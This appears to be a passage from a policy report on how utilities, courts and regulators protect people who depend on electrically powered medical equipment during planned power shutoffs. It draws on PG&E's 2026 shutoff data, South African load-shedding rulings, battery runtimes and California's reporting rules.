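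Sharing most helped people who had no equipment of their own. But 54°F (12°C) is still dangerously cold for a frail person, and the results come from a simulation of one feeder. In the paper's example home, the utility charged the battery by day and used it for the community at night. That would be a poor arrangement for a household that bought its battery to run a ventilator, so any real scheme would have to exclude medical batteries.

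The mandatory list is the most useful part for medically dependent customers, and it could add little to everyone else's outages. Suppose a feeder serves 1,000 homes that each need 3 kilowatts, and only half of that power is available. If everyone takes turns, each home is off for 12 hours a day. If 50 medically dependent homes stay on throughout, the other 950 are off for about 12 hours and 38 minutes. Exempting the whole feeder to protect those 50 homes would save no power. Home-by-home switching also removes one incentive for false enrolment, because registering one home no longer keeps the neighbours' power on.

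It would still miss everyone who isn't registered. The program also favours homes that use less power, the opposite of the bias in models that minimise lost electricity. A home that draws 6 kilowatts takes the place of two that draw 3, so it needs twice the score to get a turn. This would work against a disabled person who isn't on the mandatory list and who relies on electric heating as well as equipment.

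Disconnecting homes through individual meters has technical limits. Some meters, especially those for large buildings, have no remote switch, and utilities can't treat tenants on a shared meter separately. When power returns to many homes at once after hours in the cold, their heaters all start together, and the surge can overload the line. A system that can disconnect every home in a city by radio is also an obvious target for attackers. Meters are too slow to replace automatic relays. Utilities could start modestly by cutting feeders for the first few minutes, as they do now, and then switching to individual meters if the shortage continues.

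Limiting each home's power may be better than cutting it off. In early 2024, the French government authorised a trial in the Puy-de-Dôme region in which smart meters could cap about 200,000 households at 3 kilovolt-amperes, roughly 3 kilowatts, for a few hours. Patients on the country's register of people at high risk in a power cut were exempt. That is enough power to run an oxygen concentrator, a refrigerator and the lights, but not much electric heating. A cap would also protect unregistered patients, whom an exemption list misses. But a household that exceeds the cap loses all power until someone turns something off, which a person who can't get out of bed may be unable to do.

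Utilities without suitable meters can rotate smaller pieces of a feeder. Sun, Kitamura and Nikovski (2022), in *Fair Blackout Rotation for Distribution Systems under Extreme Weather Events*, divide each feeder at its switches and schedule the sections. Their method weighs six aims:

- the electricity lost
- the number of switch operations
- the longest total time off for any section
- the largest number of cuts for any section
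- the gap between sections in time off
- the gap between sections in number of cuts

The method gives each aim a satisfaction score based on where the result falls between a "most desirable" value and a "least tolerable" one. A utility could set the least tolerable outage time according to how long local patients' batteries last. However, the method adds up a section's hours without power over the whole emergency, so four separate one-hour cuts would count the same as a single four-hour cut. It also counts the number of cuts, which makes this worse for battery users because the single long cut would score better.

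### Whether data centres should go first

A large data centre can use as much power as a city. In the New Orleans emergency, 600 MW of cuts affected about 100,000 customers. At that ratio, disconnecting a 300 MW data centre in the same area could have spared about 50,000 of them. Such sites usually have their own connection to the grid, so a utility can disconnect one without cutting power to any homes, and most have backup generators.

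In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which applies to new electricity users of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off remotely when ERCOT orders load shedding. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used the reserves available through the market, it can also tell large sites with enough backup generation to switch to it or reduce their demand. The law therefore lets operators cut off data centres before homes, but it doesn't guarantee that data centres will always lose power first.

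Other places have taken different routes:

| | Approach to new large users |
|---|---|
| Texas (2025 law) | Remote disconnection during load shedding, and use of on-site backup in an emergency |
| Ireland (December 2025 decision) | New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand |
| PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US (January 2026 board plan) | New large users that don't bring their own supply face earlier curtailment |

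During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Department of Energy also authorised ERCOT to call on data centres' backup generators. Ireland's approach is the most helpful to households if the new supply works in bad weather, because it can prevent the shortage. But generators that share a gas pipeline with the rest of the grid could fail in the same freeze.

Data centre owners can fairly object that their buildings may run hospital records or emergency call systems, and that a customer who pays for a firm supply expects to get it. Diesel generators also pollute the air, which matters to neighbours with lung disease. Abrupt disconnection is also risky. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia led data centres to switch about 1,500 MW to backup almost at once, and grid operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage back under control.

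These are good reasons to arrange the cuts in advance and make them gradual, but not to cut homes first. A company can move much of its computing to another site or delay it, and can identify the few systems that must stay on. A household with a ventilator has no comparable choice. Duke's experience suggests that the arrangements need live testing, which is easier with a willing company than with ten thousand homes. The gain also depends on location, because cutting power to a data centre on the far side of an overloaded line won't help.

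### What the South African courts ordered

South Africa's state power company, Eskom, was 4,000 to 6,000 MW short of demand almost all the time in early 2023 and cut power to areas on a rotating schedule. Political parties, unions and two hospital doctors asked a court to exempt essential services from the cuts. Their list initially included mobile networks, water suppliers and small shops selling perishable food, as well as hospitals, schools and police stations.

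In May 2023, the North Gauteng High Court in Pretoria found in *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* that the state had infringed the constitutional rights to healthcare, security and education. It gave the Minister of Public Enterprises 60 days to take all reasonable steps to prevent power interruptions at public health facilities, public schools and police stations.

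The court faced the same wiring problem as every utility. As far as the applicants could find out, 93 public hospitals had no exemption. Some were so "embedded" in the surrounding network that sparing them would have meant sparing a suburb or even a whole town, which would have saved no power. The judges therefore required the minister to keep the buildings powered but let him choose how. If he could not exempt a building, he could supply it with a generator or another source.

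The government replied that every public hospital already had generators. The court said this was "simply not good enough". Many generators could not run all of a hospital's equipment, and some ran out of diesel, which hospitals were buying with money meant for salaries and medicines. This is evidence against assuming that it is safe to cut power to a site with a generator.

The government also argued that judges should not run energy policy. The court agreed that it could not take over the national plan to end the shortage, but it distinguished that plan from emergency relief for a limited set of buildings. It rejected the lack of a budget as an excuse. The minister sought to appeal, arguing in part that he had no power to generate electricity and so could not carry out the order.

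That order lapsed when the applicants withdrew the rest of their case in September 2023. On 1 December, the North Gauteng High Court in Pretoria ruled on a related application by another party. Its summary begins, "If courts could end load shedding, they would but they cannot." The court declared that years of poor planning and maintenance had breached several rights, including the right to life. It ordered the Minister of Electricity to protect the same three kinds of institution by 31 January 2024.

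The state fought this order as well. In May 2024, the High Court refused Eskom and the government permission to appeal, The Citizen reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal then refused the government but let Eskom appeal, according to Beaumont's *ActionSA Will Fight Any Eskom Litigation That Overturns Landmark Loadshedding Judgement*, a statement from one of the parties that brought the case. In South African law, an appeal normally suspends an order, so a hospital could not rely on this order while the dispute continued.

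Neither order covers a private home with a ventilator, but the court's reasoning about the right to life would seem to apply there too, as would its practical solution. If a home is too embedded in the grid to exempt from blackouts, the state could supply a battery. Judges might hesitate to go that far, because there are many more such homes than hospitals and their number is harder to establish.

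A later case shows the limits of exemption by court order. Sonae Arauco, a manufacturer, had won a temporary order that stopped Eskom and the local municipality from cutting its power. The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned that order in December 2024 in *Eskom Holdings Soc Ltd and Another v Sonae Arauco (Pty) Ltd* (2024). The court held that national codes make Eskom ultimately responsible for protecting the grid, so Eskom must make the cuts itself where a municipality fails to. A patient who asked a court to keep a circuit on would face the same difficulty. Asking for a battery instead would avoid it, because Eskom could still cut the circuit.

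## Warning people and keeping their equipment running

A battery can protect a patient without changing which circuit the utility cuts, but it has to be fully charged when the power goes off and last until the power returns. There is usually time to prepare before a fire shutoff. California regulates how utilities warn people during that time, and PG&E's report on its May 2026 shutoff gives detailed results.

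### Who gets a notice, and when

| Notice | When | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 48 to 72 hours before | Emergency agencies, local governments, critical facilities and community groups |
| Watch | 24 to 48 hours before | The same groups and all affected customers |
| Warning | 1 to 4 hours before, if possible | The same |
| Power off | When the cut begins | The same |
| Weather all-clear | Before crews restore power, with an estimated time | The same |
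| Restoration | When the power is back | The same |

The CPUC sets minimum notice times, but its guidelines ask utilities to meet them "whenever possible", as PG&E points out in its report. Households usually hear about a shutoff a day or so after their county emergency office does. That delay could matter for a patient whose daughter has to drive in from another city.

Warning everyone earlier would also cause more false alarms. Before the May shutoff, PG&E told 2,802 of the customers it had warned, about 38%, that they would keep their power. A patient who paid for a hotel they didn't need may ignore the next warning.

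A utility can't wait until it makes the final decision to shut off power before sending the last warning. In May, PG&E cut off the first customers 14 minutes after its decision. Nearly all customers got the warning due one to four hours before a shutoff, so PG&E must have sent it to customers on the first circuits before deciding.

### What counts as reaching someone

Medical baseline customers and customers who have declared themselves vulnerable get the same automated calls, texts and emails as everyone else. For these two groups, PG&E then repeats the calls and texts every hour until someone answers the phone, replies to a text or opens an email. If nobody does, an employee visits the home while the hourly messages continue. If nobody comes to the door, the employee leaves a printed notice on it.

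Twice a day, PG&E also gives county and tribal emergency managers a list of the people who haven't responded. It has no way to track whether those managers contact anyone.

PG&E counts all of these outcomes as a "successful positive notification", even the notice on the door. These are its results for May:

| | Medical baseline | Self-identified vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Customers on the shutoff list | 298 | 103 |
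| Customers PG&E tried to reach before the cut | 298 | 102 |
| Customers it counts as reached before the cut | 298 | 100 |

Only 232 medical baseline customers lost power. The 298 includes tenants on shared meters, and probably people whom PG&E later took off the list.

PG&E reported that it missed none of the 298 medical baseline customers. But it didn't report how many answered a message, how many met an employee at the door and how many got only a printed notice. Someone in the last group may have been asleep, in hospital or unable to get to the door. PG&E already sends the counties a list of customers who haven't responded, so it could easily publish the breakdown.

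PG&E reached two of the three vulnerable customers it had missed by phone after the power was off. It had not tried to contact one of those two beforehand. A locked gate kept an employee from reaching the third customer's front door. PG&E rightly didn't count that visit as a success, but it would have counted a notice left on the door, even if the customer never saw it.

Even a confirmed message shows only that somebody received it. A patient can understand the warning but have a battery that lasts only three hours. Asking how long the backup lasts, whether anyone can help and whether the patient plans to leave would make the call more useful. A patient who lives alone and has three hours of backup should get a visit before the power goes off.

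PG&E pays for conversations like this, but on a small scale. Its partner 211, a phone service that connects people with social services, asks households about their electrical equipment, writes a safety plan and checks on them during shutoffs. According to PG&E's July 2026 update, the 211 service completed 472 of these assessments in the first half of the year, and a network of disability centres did another 534. By comparison, about 74,500 people on medical baseline or the self-identified list live in high fire-threat areas.

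California's large utilities have also agreed on a better measure of success. They survey people with disabilities and other needs to find out what share could keep using necessary medical equipment throughout a shutoff. Although the survey covers the right outcome, it can't include anyone who died and may miss people who went to hospital.

### People the warnings missed

Of the 4,583 customers who lost power in May, 24 got no notice of the planned cut, and one got it only after the cut had begun. PG&E says its system showed no valid contact details for any of the 25, and that it doesn't consider such cases failures if an investigation confirms this. The late notice appears to have gone to one of the vulnerable customers whom PG&E eventually reached by phone, which would mean that a working number existed somewhere.

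These 25 customers were about half a percent of the total. If PG&E's count of 298 is right, none of them was on medical baseline, though some may have used equipment without registering. PG&E knew where their meters were and already had staff visiting homes in the area, so it could have sent someone to them too.

A late change in the forecast causes a different problem. On Friday 15 May, PG&E's meteorologists added areas in the inland East Bay and along the west side of the San Joaquin Valley to the shutoffs due on Sunday. By then it was too late to give 64 local government bodies and 124 critical facilities in those areas the 48-to-72-hour notice. PG&E doesn't count these missed notices as failures either, since it can't warn people about a shutoff it doesn't yet expect.

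Another 80 ordinary customers joined the list too late for the 24-to-48-hour notice. PG&E attributes this to "operational feedback", not to the weather. A customer who joins late loses the time when someone could deliver a battery or arrange a ride. Four hours may be enough to charge a battery the patient already owns, but it is probably not enough to find one.

PG&E lists some places where the forecast wind is just below its threshold, partly because a stronger wind could otherwise force it to add them late and cut their power with almost no notice. This is a good reason to warn people there, but not to cut their power if the wind stays below the threshold.

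The figure of 24 also leaves out some people who lost power briefly. Before the shutoff, a vehicle hit a pole, and PG&E connected 92 customers to a neighbouring circuit to keep their power on. It then shut off that circuit because of fire weather. The 92 had not been on the shutoff list, so they presumably had no warning. They were without power for about 1.3 hours, which is long enough to endanger someone who depends fully on a ventilator with a worn battery. PG&E doesn't include them in the 4,583.

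Some messages were wrong. PG&E told 22 customers that their power was back when it was still off. It corrected 15 of these messages within minutes, but the other seven customers waited about two and a half hours for a correction. A patient staying with relatives could have gone home to a house without power. In three other cases, the hourly repeats designed to make sure that vulnerable people got a warning continued after PG&E had told the customer that the shutoff was cancelled.

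### How long a battery runs an oxygen concentrator

The time a battery lasts is

*runtime = capacity × share that reaches the equipment ÷ power drawn*

A large home oxygen concentrator draws about 300 watts. A common size of portable battery stores about 1,000 watt-hours, of which perhaps 85% reaches the equipment after losses in converting it to mains voltage. The battery can therefore run the concentrator for 1,000 × 0.85 ÷ 300, or about 2.8 hours. The table compares this with runtimes for other typical equipment, also assuming 85%.

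| Battery | What it powers | Runtime | Lasts 30 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, 1,000 Wh | Home concentrator (300 W) | 2.8 hours | No |
| Portable, 2,000 Wh | Home concentrator (300 W) | 5.7 hours | No |
| Portable, 1,000 Wh | Small portable concentrator (60 W) | 14.2 hours | No |
| Home, 13,500 Wh | Home concentrator alone (300 W) | 38.3 hours | Yes |
| Home, 13,500 Wh | Concentrator, refrigerator and lights (600 W) | 19.1 hours | No |

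Thirty hours is a realistic test because, in May, 72 of the 232 medical baseline customers were on circuits where more than 30 hours passed between the first customer losing power and the last getting it back. On one circuit, the gap was about 36.5 hours.

Running a home concentrator for 30 hours would take eleven of the 1,000 watt-hour batteries. A patient on 2 litres a minute could instead manage with six portable oxygen cylinders, or with five cylinders and one battery. The battery replaces only one cylinder for this patient, but it keeps the concentrator running while the patient finds a cylinder or waits for a lift.

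The same battery may be enough for other equipment. A breathing machine for sleep apnoea that draws 40 watts could run on it for about 21 hours, or two full nights. If a programme reports only the number of batteries delivered, its figures don't show that the sleep apnoea patient is better protected than the concentrator user.

### What PG&E's battery and generator programmes provide

Several of these programmes also serve people on lines with PG&E's "enhanced powerline safety settings", which switch a line off almost instantly when something touches it. These outages come without warning. The figures are from PG&E's July update.

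| Programme | Who can use it | What it provides | Total so far | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable Battery Program | Medical baseline or self-identified vulnerable customers with at least one fire shutoff or three fast-switching outages since 2024 | A portable battery | About 28,180 since 2020 | 115 |
| Residential Storage Initiative | Customers with many fast-switching outages and no backup who have low incomes, are on medical baseline, or are self-identified vulnerable and use medical or assistive equipment | A free home battery | About 4,700 since 2022 | 472 |
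| Generator and Battery Rebate Program | Customers in high-fire-risk areas or on fast-switching lines | $300, plus $200 for low incomes | 14,576 rebates | 813 |
| Backup Power Transfer Meter | Customers in high-fire-threat districts or on fast-switching lines | A meter that switches the house to a connected generator when the grid fails | About 12,855 since 2021 | About 1,025 |

PG&E prioritises portable batteries for people who use medical equipment or assistive technology and have not had help from a similar programme. This spring it assessed 741 people and delivered 115 batteries, after delivering none in the first three months of the year. Some of the people assessed may not have needed a battery, while others may still have been waiting for one as the fire season approached.

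The portable batteries distributed since 2020 would cover 38% of the 74,500 people on the two lists in high-fire-threat areas if each battery had gone to a different person and still worked. The true share is probably lower, because some batteries have aged and some recipients have moved or died. In the May shutoff, 67 customers had a battery from the programme, compared with 401 entries on the two lists.

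Home batteries protect people for much longer but cost far more. A state incentive programme allocated $110.7 million to PG&E's medical baseline customers, and 4,494 of their systems were connected to the grid by June 2026. That is roughly $25,000 per system, though the two figures may not cover the same projects. This part of the programme closed to new applications at the end of 2025. PG&E expects a state law to provide new funding for storage and solar panels.

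A generator can outlast either kind of battery if someone refuels it. The rebate comes after the purchase, so it doesn't help a patient who can't afford to buy a generator. The transfer meter removes the need to run cables through the house, but someone still has to fetch fuel and keep the generator outdoors, away from windows.

All these totals are PG&E's own counts of what it supplied. They don't show how many batteries still hold a charge, or how many kept a patient out of hospital. An independent evaluator could visit a random sample of homes and time how long each battery runs the patient's equipment. Comparing hospital visits between people who received batteries early and those who received them late would be harder, because PG&E gives batteries first to people who lose power often.

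### Keeping power on nearby

Switching off smaller pieces of a circuit kept the power on for far more customers in May than any other method. PG&E had fitted extra switches near the edges of its fire-risk areas, and opening them spared about 32,272 customers on 27 circuits, seven times as many as the company cut off. This comparison assumes PG&E would otherwise have shut off the larger areas, so it depends on how carefully the company drew them.

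These switches also protect people who never registered. But they can't help a home on the dangerous stretch of line, and they have to be in the right place. In May, 74 customers outside the danger area lost power because they were beyond the switch that PG&E had planned to open. Crews restored their power after about 1.3 hours using other switches further along.

Temporary generators made little difference. PG&E used them to keep the power on for four individual customers, including one critical facility. It had more than 70 generators in reserve, which could run for 10 to 38 hours at three-quarters load before needing fuel. The smallest, at 32 kilowatts, could power 80 home oxygen concentrators at that load. But the 80 patients would be in different houses, and PG&E might have shut off the lines between them because of the fire risk.

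PG&E's general rules also favour larger groups. It normally sends a generator only when it expects an outage of at least 50,000 customer minutes. One home without power for 30 hours accounts for 1,800 customer minutes, so it would take 28 such homes to qualify. PG&E makes exceptions for critical facilities, and it meets its commitments to places such as fire stations, water systems and 911 call centres before it helps customers on life support. That order is reasonable for large generators, but it means that homes need their own equipment.

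Microgrids can keep the power on in a town centre while the lines into it are shut off. PG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026) lists 13 on local lines, four of which would have temporary generators in place for the fire season. They usually supply buildings such as fire stations, shops and clinics, and their customers typically lose power for less than half an hour. PG&E used none in the May shutoff because none could serve the areas it cut off. A patient on a remote road will seldom be inside a microgrid.

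### Moving the person instead

PG&E opened six community resource centres in May, and 1,252 people visited them. Five of the six were outdoors, which made them poorly suited to people with lung disease on windy days when there might be wildfire smoke.

PG&E opened no centres in eight of the 15 affected counties because it judged the effect there to be small. At least 38 of the 232 medical baseline customers who lost power were on circuits in those counties. Some may have been close to a centre across the county line. Most people who answered a survey at the centres had travelled less than five miles, but the survey couldn't include anyone who stayed at home because the centre was too far away.

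State rules require centres to open from at least 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. during a shutoff, so they may be closed for ten hours overnight. Running a home concentrator for that long takes 3,000 watt-hours, or four of the portable batteries in the runtime example. A patient who charges batteries at a centre all day may still need somewhere else to sleep.

A hotel with power solves that problem if the patient can get there. During the May shutoff, PG&E's partners provided ten hotel stays and delivered three batteries. They also had accessible transport available, but nobody asked for a ride then or during another shutoff in June. Perhaps everyone who needed a ride had family or friends to help, or perhaps the people who most needed one didn't know about the service or couldn't arrange it in time. PG&E could find out by offering a ride during the confirmation call.

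### Sending mobile batteries where people need them most

Large batteries on vehicles could supply several homes or a shelter. Dugan (2024), in *An Equity-Centered Methodology to Mitigate the Consequences of Long-Duration Power Outages*, built an optimisation model for choosing where to send them after a disaster. Giving priority to vulnerable customers moved more energy to the people who needed it most without reducing the total restored.

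This result makes sense when batteries are scarce. A battery delivers about the same amount of energy wherever people can use all of it, so sending it to a more vulnerable neighbourhood barely reduces the total energy delivered. The result may not hold if the vulnerable customers live far apart, because batteries deliver no power while they are being moved.

The model scores each census tract separately on health, preparedness and ability to evacuate. The health score includes Medicare figures on electrical medical equipment. One tract outranks another only if it is at least as vulnerable on all three scores, so a well-prepared suburb with many ventilator users can still rank near the top. This improves on a single index that mostly measures poverty.

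The scoring may be flawed, however. Dugan reduces the data on each subject to a few statistical components, then measures a tract's distance from zero, ignoring direction. If zero represents the average tract, as it usually does in this method, an unusually healthy tract could score as high as an unusually sick one.

A later version of the model, tested on Greeley, Colorado, also plans shuttles to evacuation shelters. Because it accounted for who had left, it gave vulnerable customers more support than a plan that ignored evacuation. In a shutoff, a utility could similarly find out which patients have gone to a hotel and send its batteries to those who can't leave. In fire weather, though, a mobile battery should supply a building directly or use lines that are safe to keep live, because feeding power into a dangerous line would bring back the fire risk.

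### When backup should change the weight

Backup power has a clear advantage over a vulnerability weight because it also works when nobody chooses the circuit, as when a tree brings down a line or an automatic relay trips. A patient with reliable backup that outlasts the outage gains little from the extra weight. But if a utility lowers the weight merely because it has delivered a battery, the model will recommend more shutoffs without the patient being any safer.

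In a hypothetical circuit of 1,000 customers, 20 are registered concentrator users, each with a weight of 50, and another 30 use concentrators but never registered. The model counts an outage as 980 + 20 × 50, or 1,980 units of harm. The ratio of fire harm to outage harm in this example is 0.6, which favours leaving the power on.

The utility then gives all 20 registered patients a portable battery and lowers their weight to 1. The outage now counts as 1,000 units, and the ratio rises to about 1.19, which favours a shutoff. If the shutoff lasts 30 hours and the batteries last less than three hours, the 20 patients are in nearly as much danger as before. The 30 unregistered patients have no new battery, and they now face a shutoff that the previous ratio was too low to justify.

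If the home batteries did last 30 hours, the lower weight for the 20 would be justified. But the utility should also count the other 30, at least as an estimate. At a weight of 50 each, they would add 1,500 units to the outage's 970, for a total of 2,470. The ratio would be about 0.48, so leaving the power on would still be the better option under the model.

A utility should lower a patient's triage weight only after testing the backup with that patient's own equipment and confirming that the patient, or someone in the house, can operate it. The lower weight should apply only to power cuts that the backup can outlast with time to spare. After a long cut, the utility should raise the weight again and keep it raised until the battery has recharged or the supplier has replaced the empty cylinders.

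If backup power makes shutoffs safer, the utility can fairly argue for more of them, because each one may prevent a deadly fire. It should make that argument openly, using tested battery runtimes and an estimate of how many medically dependent customers it hasn't found. If it hands out batteries and then starts cutting power in milder weather, but can't say how long the batteries last, it is using them as an excuse.

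## Reviewing a shutoff after the event

A California utility has 10 business days after a PSPS ends to send the CPUC a report on it. The report includes the number of medical baseline customers who lost power, but the utility doesn't have to disclose whether any of them went to hospital or died.

### How the reporting rules developed

CPUC's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021) traces the shutoff rules from October 2003, when Southern California Edison cut power to about 4,000 customers around Idyllwild for 26 hours under a program it had started on its own initiative. In 2008, San Diego Gas & Electric asked the CPUC to review a plan for regular shutoffs. The CPUC rejected it the next year because the company had not accounted for the harm to customers, including people on life support. It also declared "a strong presumption that power should remain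 on".

The rejection had a limited effect, because state law already allowed utilities to cut power in an emergency without asking first. The CPUC could still set conditions and judge a shutoff afterwards. Most of its later rules concern warnings and reports.

| Year | CPUC action | What it added for medically dependent customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Decision on San Diego's shutoffs | As much notice as feasible for people on life support, and a report after each shutoff |
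| 2018 | Resolution ESRB-8 | The same kinds of protection at every investor-owned electric utility in the state |
| 2019 | First decision in rulemaking 18-12-005 | Counts of the medical baseline customers a utility tried to reach and did reach |
| 2020 | Second decision | An account of the support given to disabled people and others with extra needs, and reasons for any restoration that takes over 24 hours |
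| June 2021 | Investigation of the 2019 shutoffs | Better communication with people who need electricity for medical reasons, and a measured estimate of the harm to customers |
| June 2021 | Third set of guidelines | A search for dependent people beyond the medical baseline list, and yearly reports on batteries, hotels and transport |

The 2012 rules followed a petition from Disability Rights Advocates, a legal group, according to the California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Utility Wildfire Preparedness and Response* (2025). The committee also notes that the CPUC has concentrated on communication. The utilities largely set the criteria for cutting power, so a medically dependent customer has a much clearer right to a warning than to a well-founded decision about the shutoff itself.

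### What the investigation of 2019 found

The CPUC opened its investigation in November 2019, weeks after PG&E's largest shutoffs. The CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) concluded that PG&E, Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had all failed in some respects to protect the public. To different degrees, they had given too little thought to people with disabilities and other needs, and to the dangers of the shutoffs themselves.

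According to a CPUC summary (2021), PG&E's notices were inadequate and its communication networks went down. Southern California Edison published illegible maps and gave shutoff information only in English. SDG&E's failures were milder. For example, it set up too few round-the-clock contacts at critical facilities.

The CPUC ordered all three utilities to stop collecting revenue from customers for electricity they don't sell during shutoffs, until they could show that they had improved the way they weigh public harm. The incentive is weak because the sums are small. A typical household uses roughly 0.7 kilowatt-hours an hour. At 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lost revenue for the roughly 115,000 customer-hours of PG&E's May 2026 shutoff would be about $32,000. Businesses use more, so the real figure would be higher, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of a wildfire.

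PG&E also faced a separate penalty case. In May 2021, an administrative law judge set the penalty at $106 million, partly because the company had failed to warn about 50,000 customers and 1,100 medical baseline customers during three shutoffs. The judge subtracted $86 million that PG&E's shareholders had already paid in bill credits, as the CPUC explained when it announced the decision. The remaining $20 million was to go to:

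- medical baseline customers in the affected areas, as bill credits ($6.4 million)
- other customers in those areas, as bill credits ($12.2 million)
- a programme that provides backup batteries to disabled people ($1.4 million)

The judge's decision would become final after 30 days unless someone appealed or a commissioner asked for a review.

These penalties were for missed warnings, a failed website and inaccurate maps, and left open whether PG&E should have cut the power on each circuit. RCRC, an association of rural counties, noted that CPUC staff had not evaluated whether the decisions were reasonable in their report on the 2019 shutoffs either, because that would have taken a far more extensive inquiry.

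### What a report must contain and what an outsider can check

Since 1 May 2026, utilities have had to follow CPUC's *Template for Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event and Lessons Learned Report* (2026). A utility vice-president must sign the report under penalty of perjury. The table lists the parts that matter most for medically dependent customers.

| The report must give | What an outsider can do with it | What stays hidden |
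|---|---|---|
| The times each circuit went off and came back | Compare them with news reports and residents' own records | When each home lost and regained power |
| Medical baseline customers on each circuit, and other customers with extra needs | Add up the circuits and compare the total with the summary | Anyone who never registered, and how long anyone's backup lasts |
| Scripts and times of notices, numbers reached, and reasons for failures | Check the timing against the rules | Who understood the warning and could act on it |
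| The location and type of any damage | Look at the map and any photographs | Whether the damage would have started a fire |
| Thresholds, forecasts and actual weather, and the balance of risks | Compare the weather with public weather stations | Whatever the utility leaves out of its explanation of the model |

Utilities must also report all complaints, which the CPUC defines as "any expression of grief, pain, or dissatisfaction". A family that blamed a shutoff for a death could appear in this part of the report, but only if the family complained or filed a claim.

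Much of the data is easy to get from PG&E's page *Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, which offers spreadsheets, maps of the areas cut off and files showing where crews found damage. An outsider should still wait for corrections. In February 2026, PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026) revised the company's figures for a shutoff eight months earlier. The number of circuits considered at any stage rose from 47 to 67, and the number of large facilities cut off from high-voltage lines fell from 22 to nine.

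One of the corrections is more worrying, because a generator that starts an hour late may be useless to someone who can't breathe unaided. PG&E had counted three customers in a January 2025 shutoff, and five in the June one, as protected by backup generators. It later found that all three in January and two of the five in June had been without power for a significant time before the generators started.

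The regulator may not have caught such errors. The CPUC publishes additional yearly data from the utilities with a note that the submissions "have not been reviewed or evaluated by the CPUC". Its staff can issue citations under a programme it set up in 2023, but somebody has to find the breach first. California's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, found that Edison had failed to send 307,211 required notices during the January 2025 fires, according to the California Legislature's *SB 292* (2025), an analysis of a bill on shutoff reports. The number of customers affected may be smaller, because one customer can miss several notices.

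California still requires more reporting than some other states. Oregon requires each utility to file one report a year on its fire-season shutoffs and the lessons from them. In Colorado, Xcel Energy cut off about 55,000 customers in April 2024, in its first shutoff of this kind there, and the state regulator opened an inquiry afterwards. Regulators can ask harder questions in an inquiry than on a form, but a utility that knows the questions in advance can start recording the answers before it cuts the power. This is a good reason for Colorado and Oregon to adopt something like California's template.

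### The bill that would have required more

SB 292, which State Senator Cervantes introduced in 2025, did not become law. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 78–0, according to the California Legislature. CalMatters' *SB 292* (2025) records that Governor Newsom vetoed it on 3 October 2025 and that the Senate struck it from its files on 2 March 2026.

The bill would have made utilities work with disability groups and others on a public plan for supporting people during shutoffs. It would have put the requirement for a post-event report into state law and required the CPUC to decide by January 2027 whether the report should include map data and figures for each census tract. City-owned utilities would have had to publish yearly figures on their outages.

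In his veto message, Newsom called the bill "duplicative" of work the CPUC was already doing (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025). He was largely right about the shutoff data. The CPUC's 2026 template requires map files, the yearly reports already include figures by census tract, and the big utilities already publish support plans. The veto mattered more for city-owned utilities, which the CPUC's template doesn't cover. Los Angeles's city utility doesn't carry out fire shutoffs, but about 155,000 of its customers had no power on the afternoon of 8 January 2025.

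Even if Newsom had signed it, the bill would not have required anyone to find out what happened to patients.

### No count of deaths or hospital visits

The CPUC's template has no field for deaths, ambulance calls or hospital admissions among the people cut off, though a utility must list every damaged crossarm. The utility that disconnected 232 medical baseline customers in May 2026 doesn't have to find out whether any of them died within a week.

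California's general accident rules partly fill the gap by requiring utilities to report deaths and hospital admissions that somebody attributes to their equipment. The rules suit an electrocution, where the connection is obvious. It is less clear whether they cover a patient whose oxygen concentrator stopped because the utility cut the power on purpose. They also don't help if nobody connects the harm to the shutoff, which can happen because a paramedic may record only that a man with lung disease collapsed at home.

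There are reasonable arguments for giving this work to a health agency instead of the utility. The utility has no right to see hospital records, and a company that may be liable for a death shouldn't decide what caused it. California already collects the necessary records, which Wilner and colleagues used in their study of earlier shutoffs. But that study came years after the shutoffs, and no utility could learn from it which of its customers had been harmed.

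The gap also affects later decisions, because any deaths that nobody counted are missing from the death rate in PG&E's risk-benefit tool.

### What damage on a dead line proves

After a shutoff, utilities cite the broken equipment and debris that crews find as evidence that the shutoff was necessary. In August 2021, for example, crews found at least ten cases of damage or hazards, and PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021) said at least four could have started fires.

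Wind damage found on the lines after a shutoff is evidence that the shutoff was justified. It shows that the wind was strong enough to break things, and a wire that falls while dead would probably have fallen while live. But for a disaster to follow, the damage also has to cause a spark, the spark has to land on something dry enough to burn, and the fire has to spread faster than people can put it out.

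Outages are far more common than fires. PG&E's outage model is based on about 650,000 outages over 17 years, or roughly 38,000 a year. California's three big utilities together reported 4,550 fires along their lines from 2014 to 2021, or about 570 a year. Even if all of those fires had been PG&E's, only about 1.5% of its outages would have started one. The share must be higher in dry wind, which is when shutoffs happen, but it is unlikely to be close to 100%.

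Suppose crews find four damaged spots after a shutoff. If each had a 10% chance of starting a fire, and each fire had a 20% chance of becoming catastrophic (both made-up figures), the chance that the shutoff prevented at least one catastrophe is about 8%. That may amply justify the shutoff if the fire could have destroyed a town, but it is very different from preventing four fires.

The maps of simulated fires that PG&E published after the May 2026 shutoff would be less misleading if each one also included the probability of ignition.

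A clean inspection doesn't prove that a shutoff was unnecessary. A branch that blows against a dead line and falls to the ground may leave nothing for a crew to find, even though it could have thrown sparks if the line had been live.

### Who loses power most often

Researchers can also use the reports to study which communities lose power in shutoffs. In *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*, Vilgalys (2023) matched shutoffs from 2013 through 2021 with maps of 5,411 circuits, about a fifth of which had lost power at least once. Each circuit had two scores from 0 to 100, one for poverty, unemployment, education, English proficiency and housing costs, and one for rates of asthma, heart disease and low birth weight.

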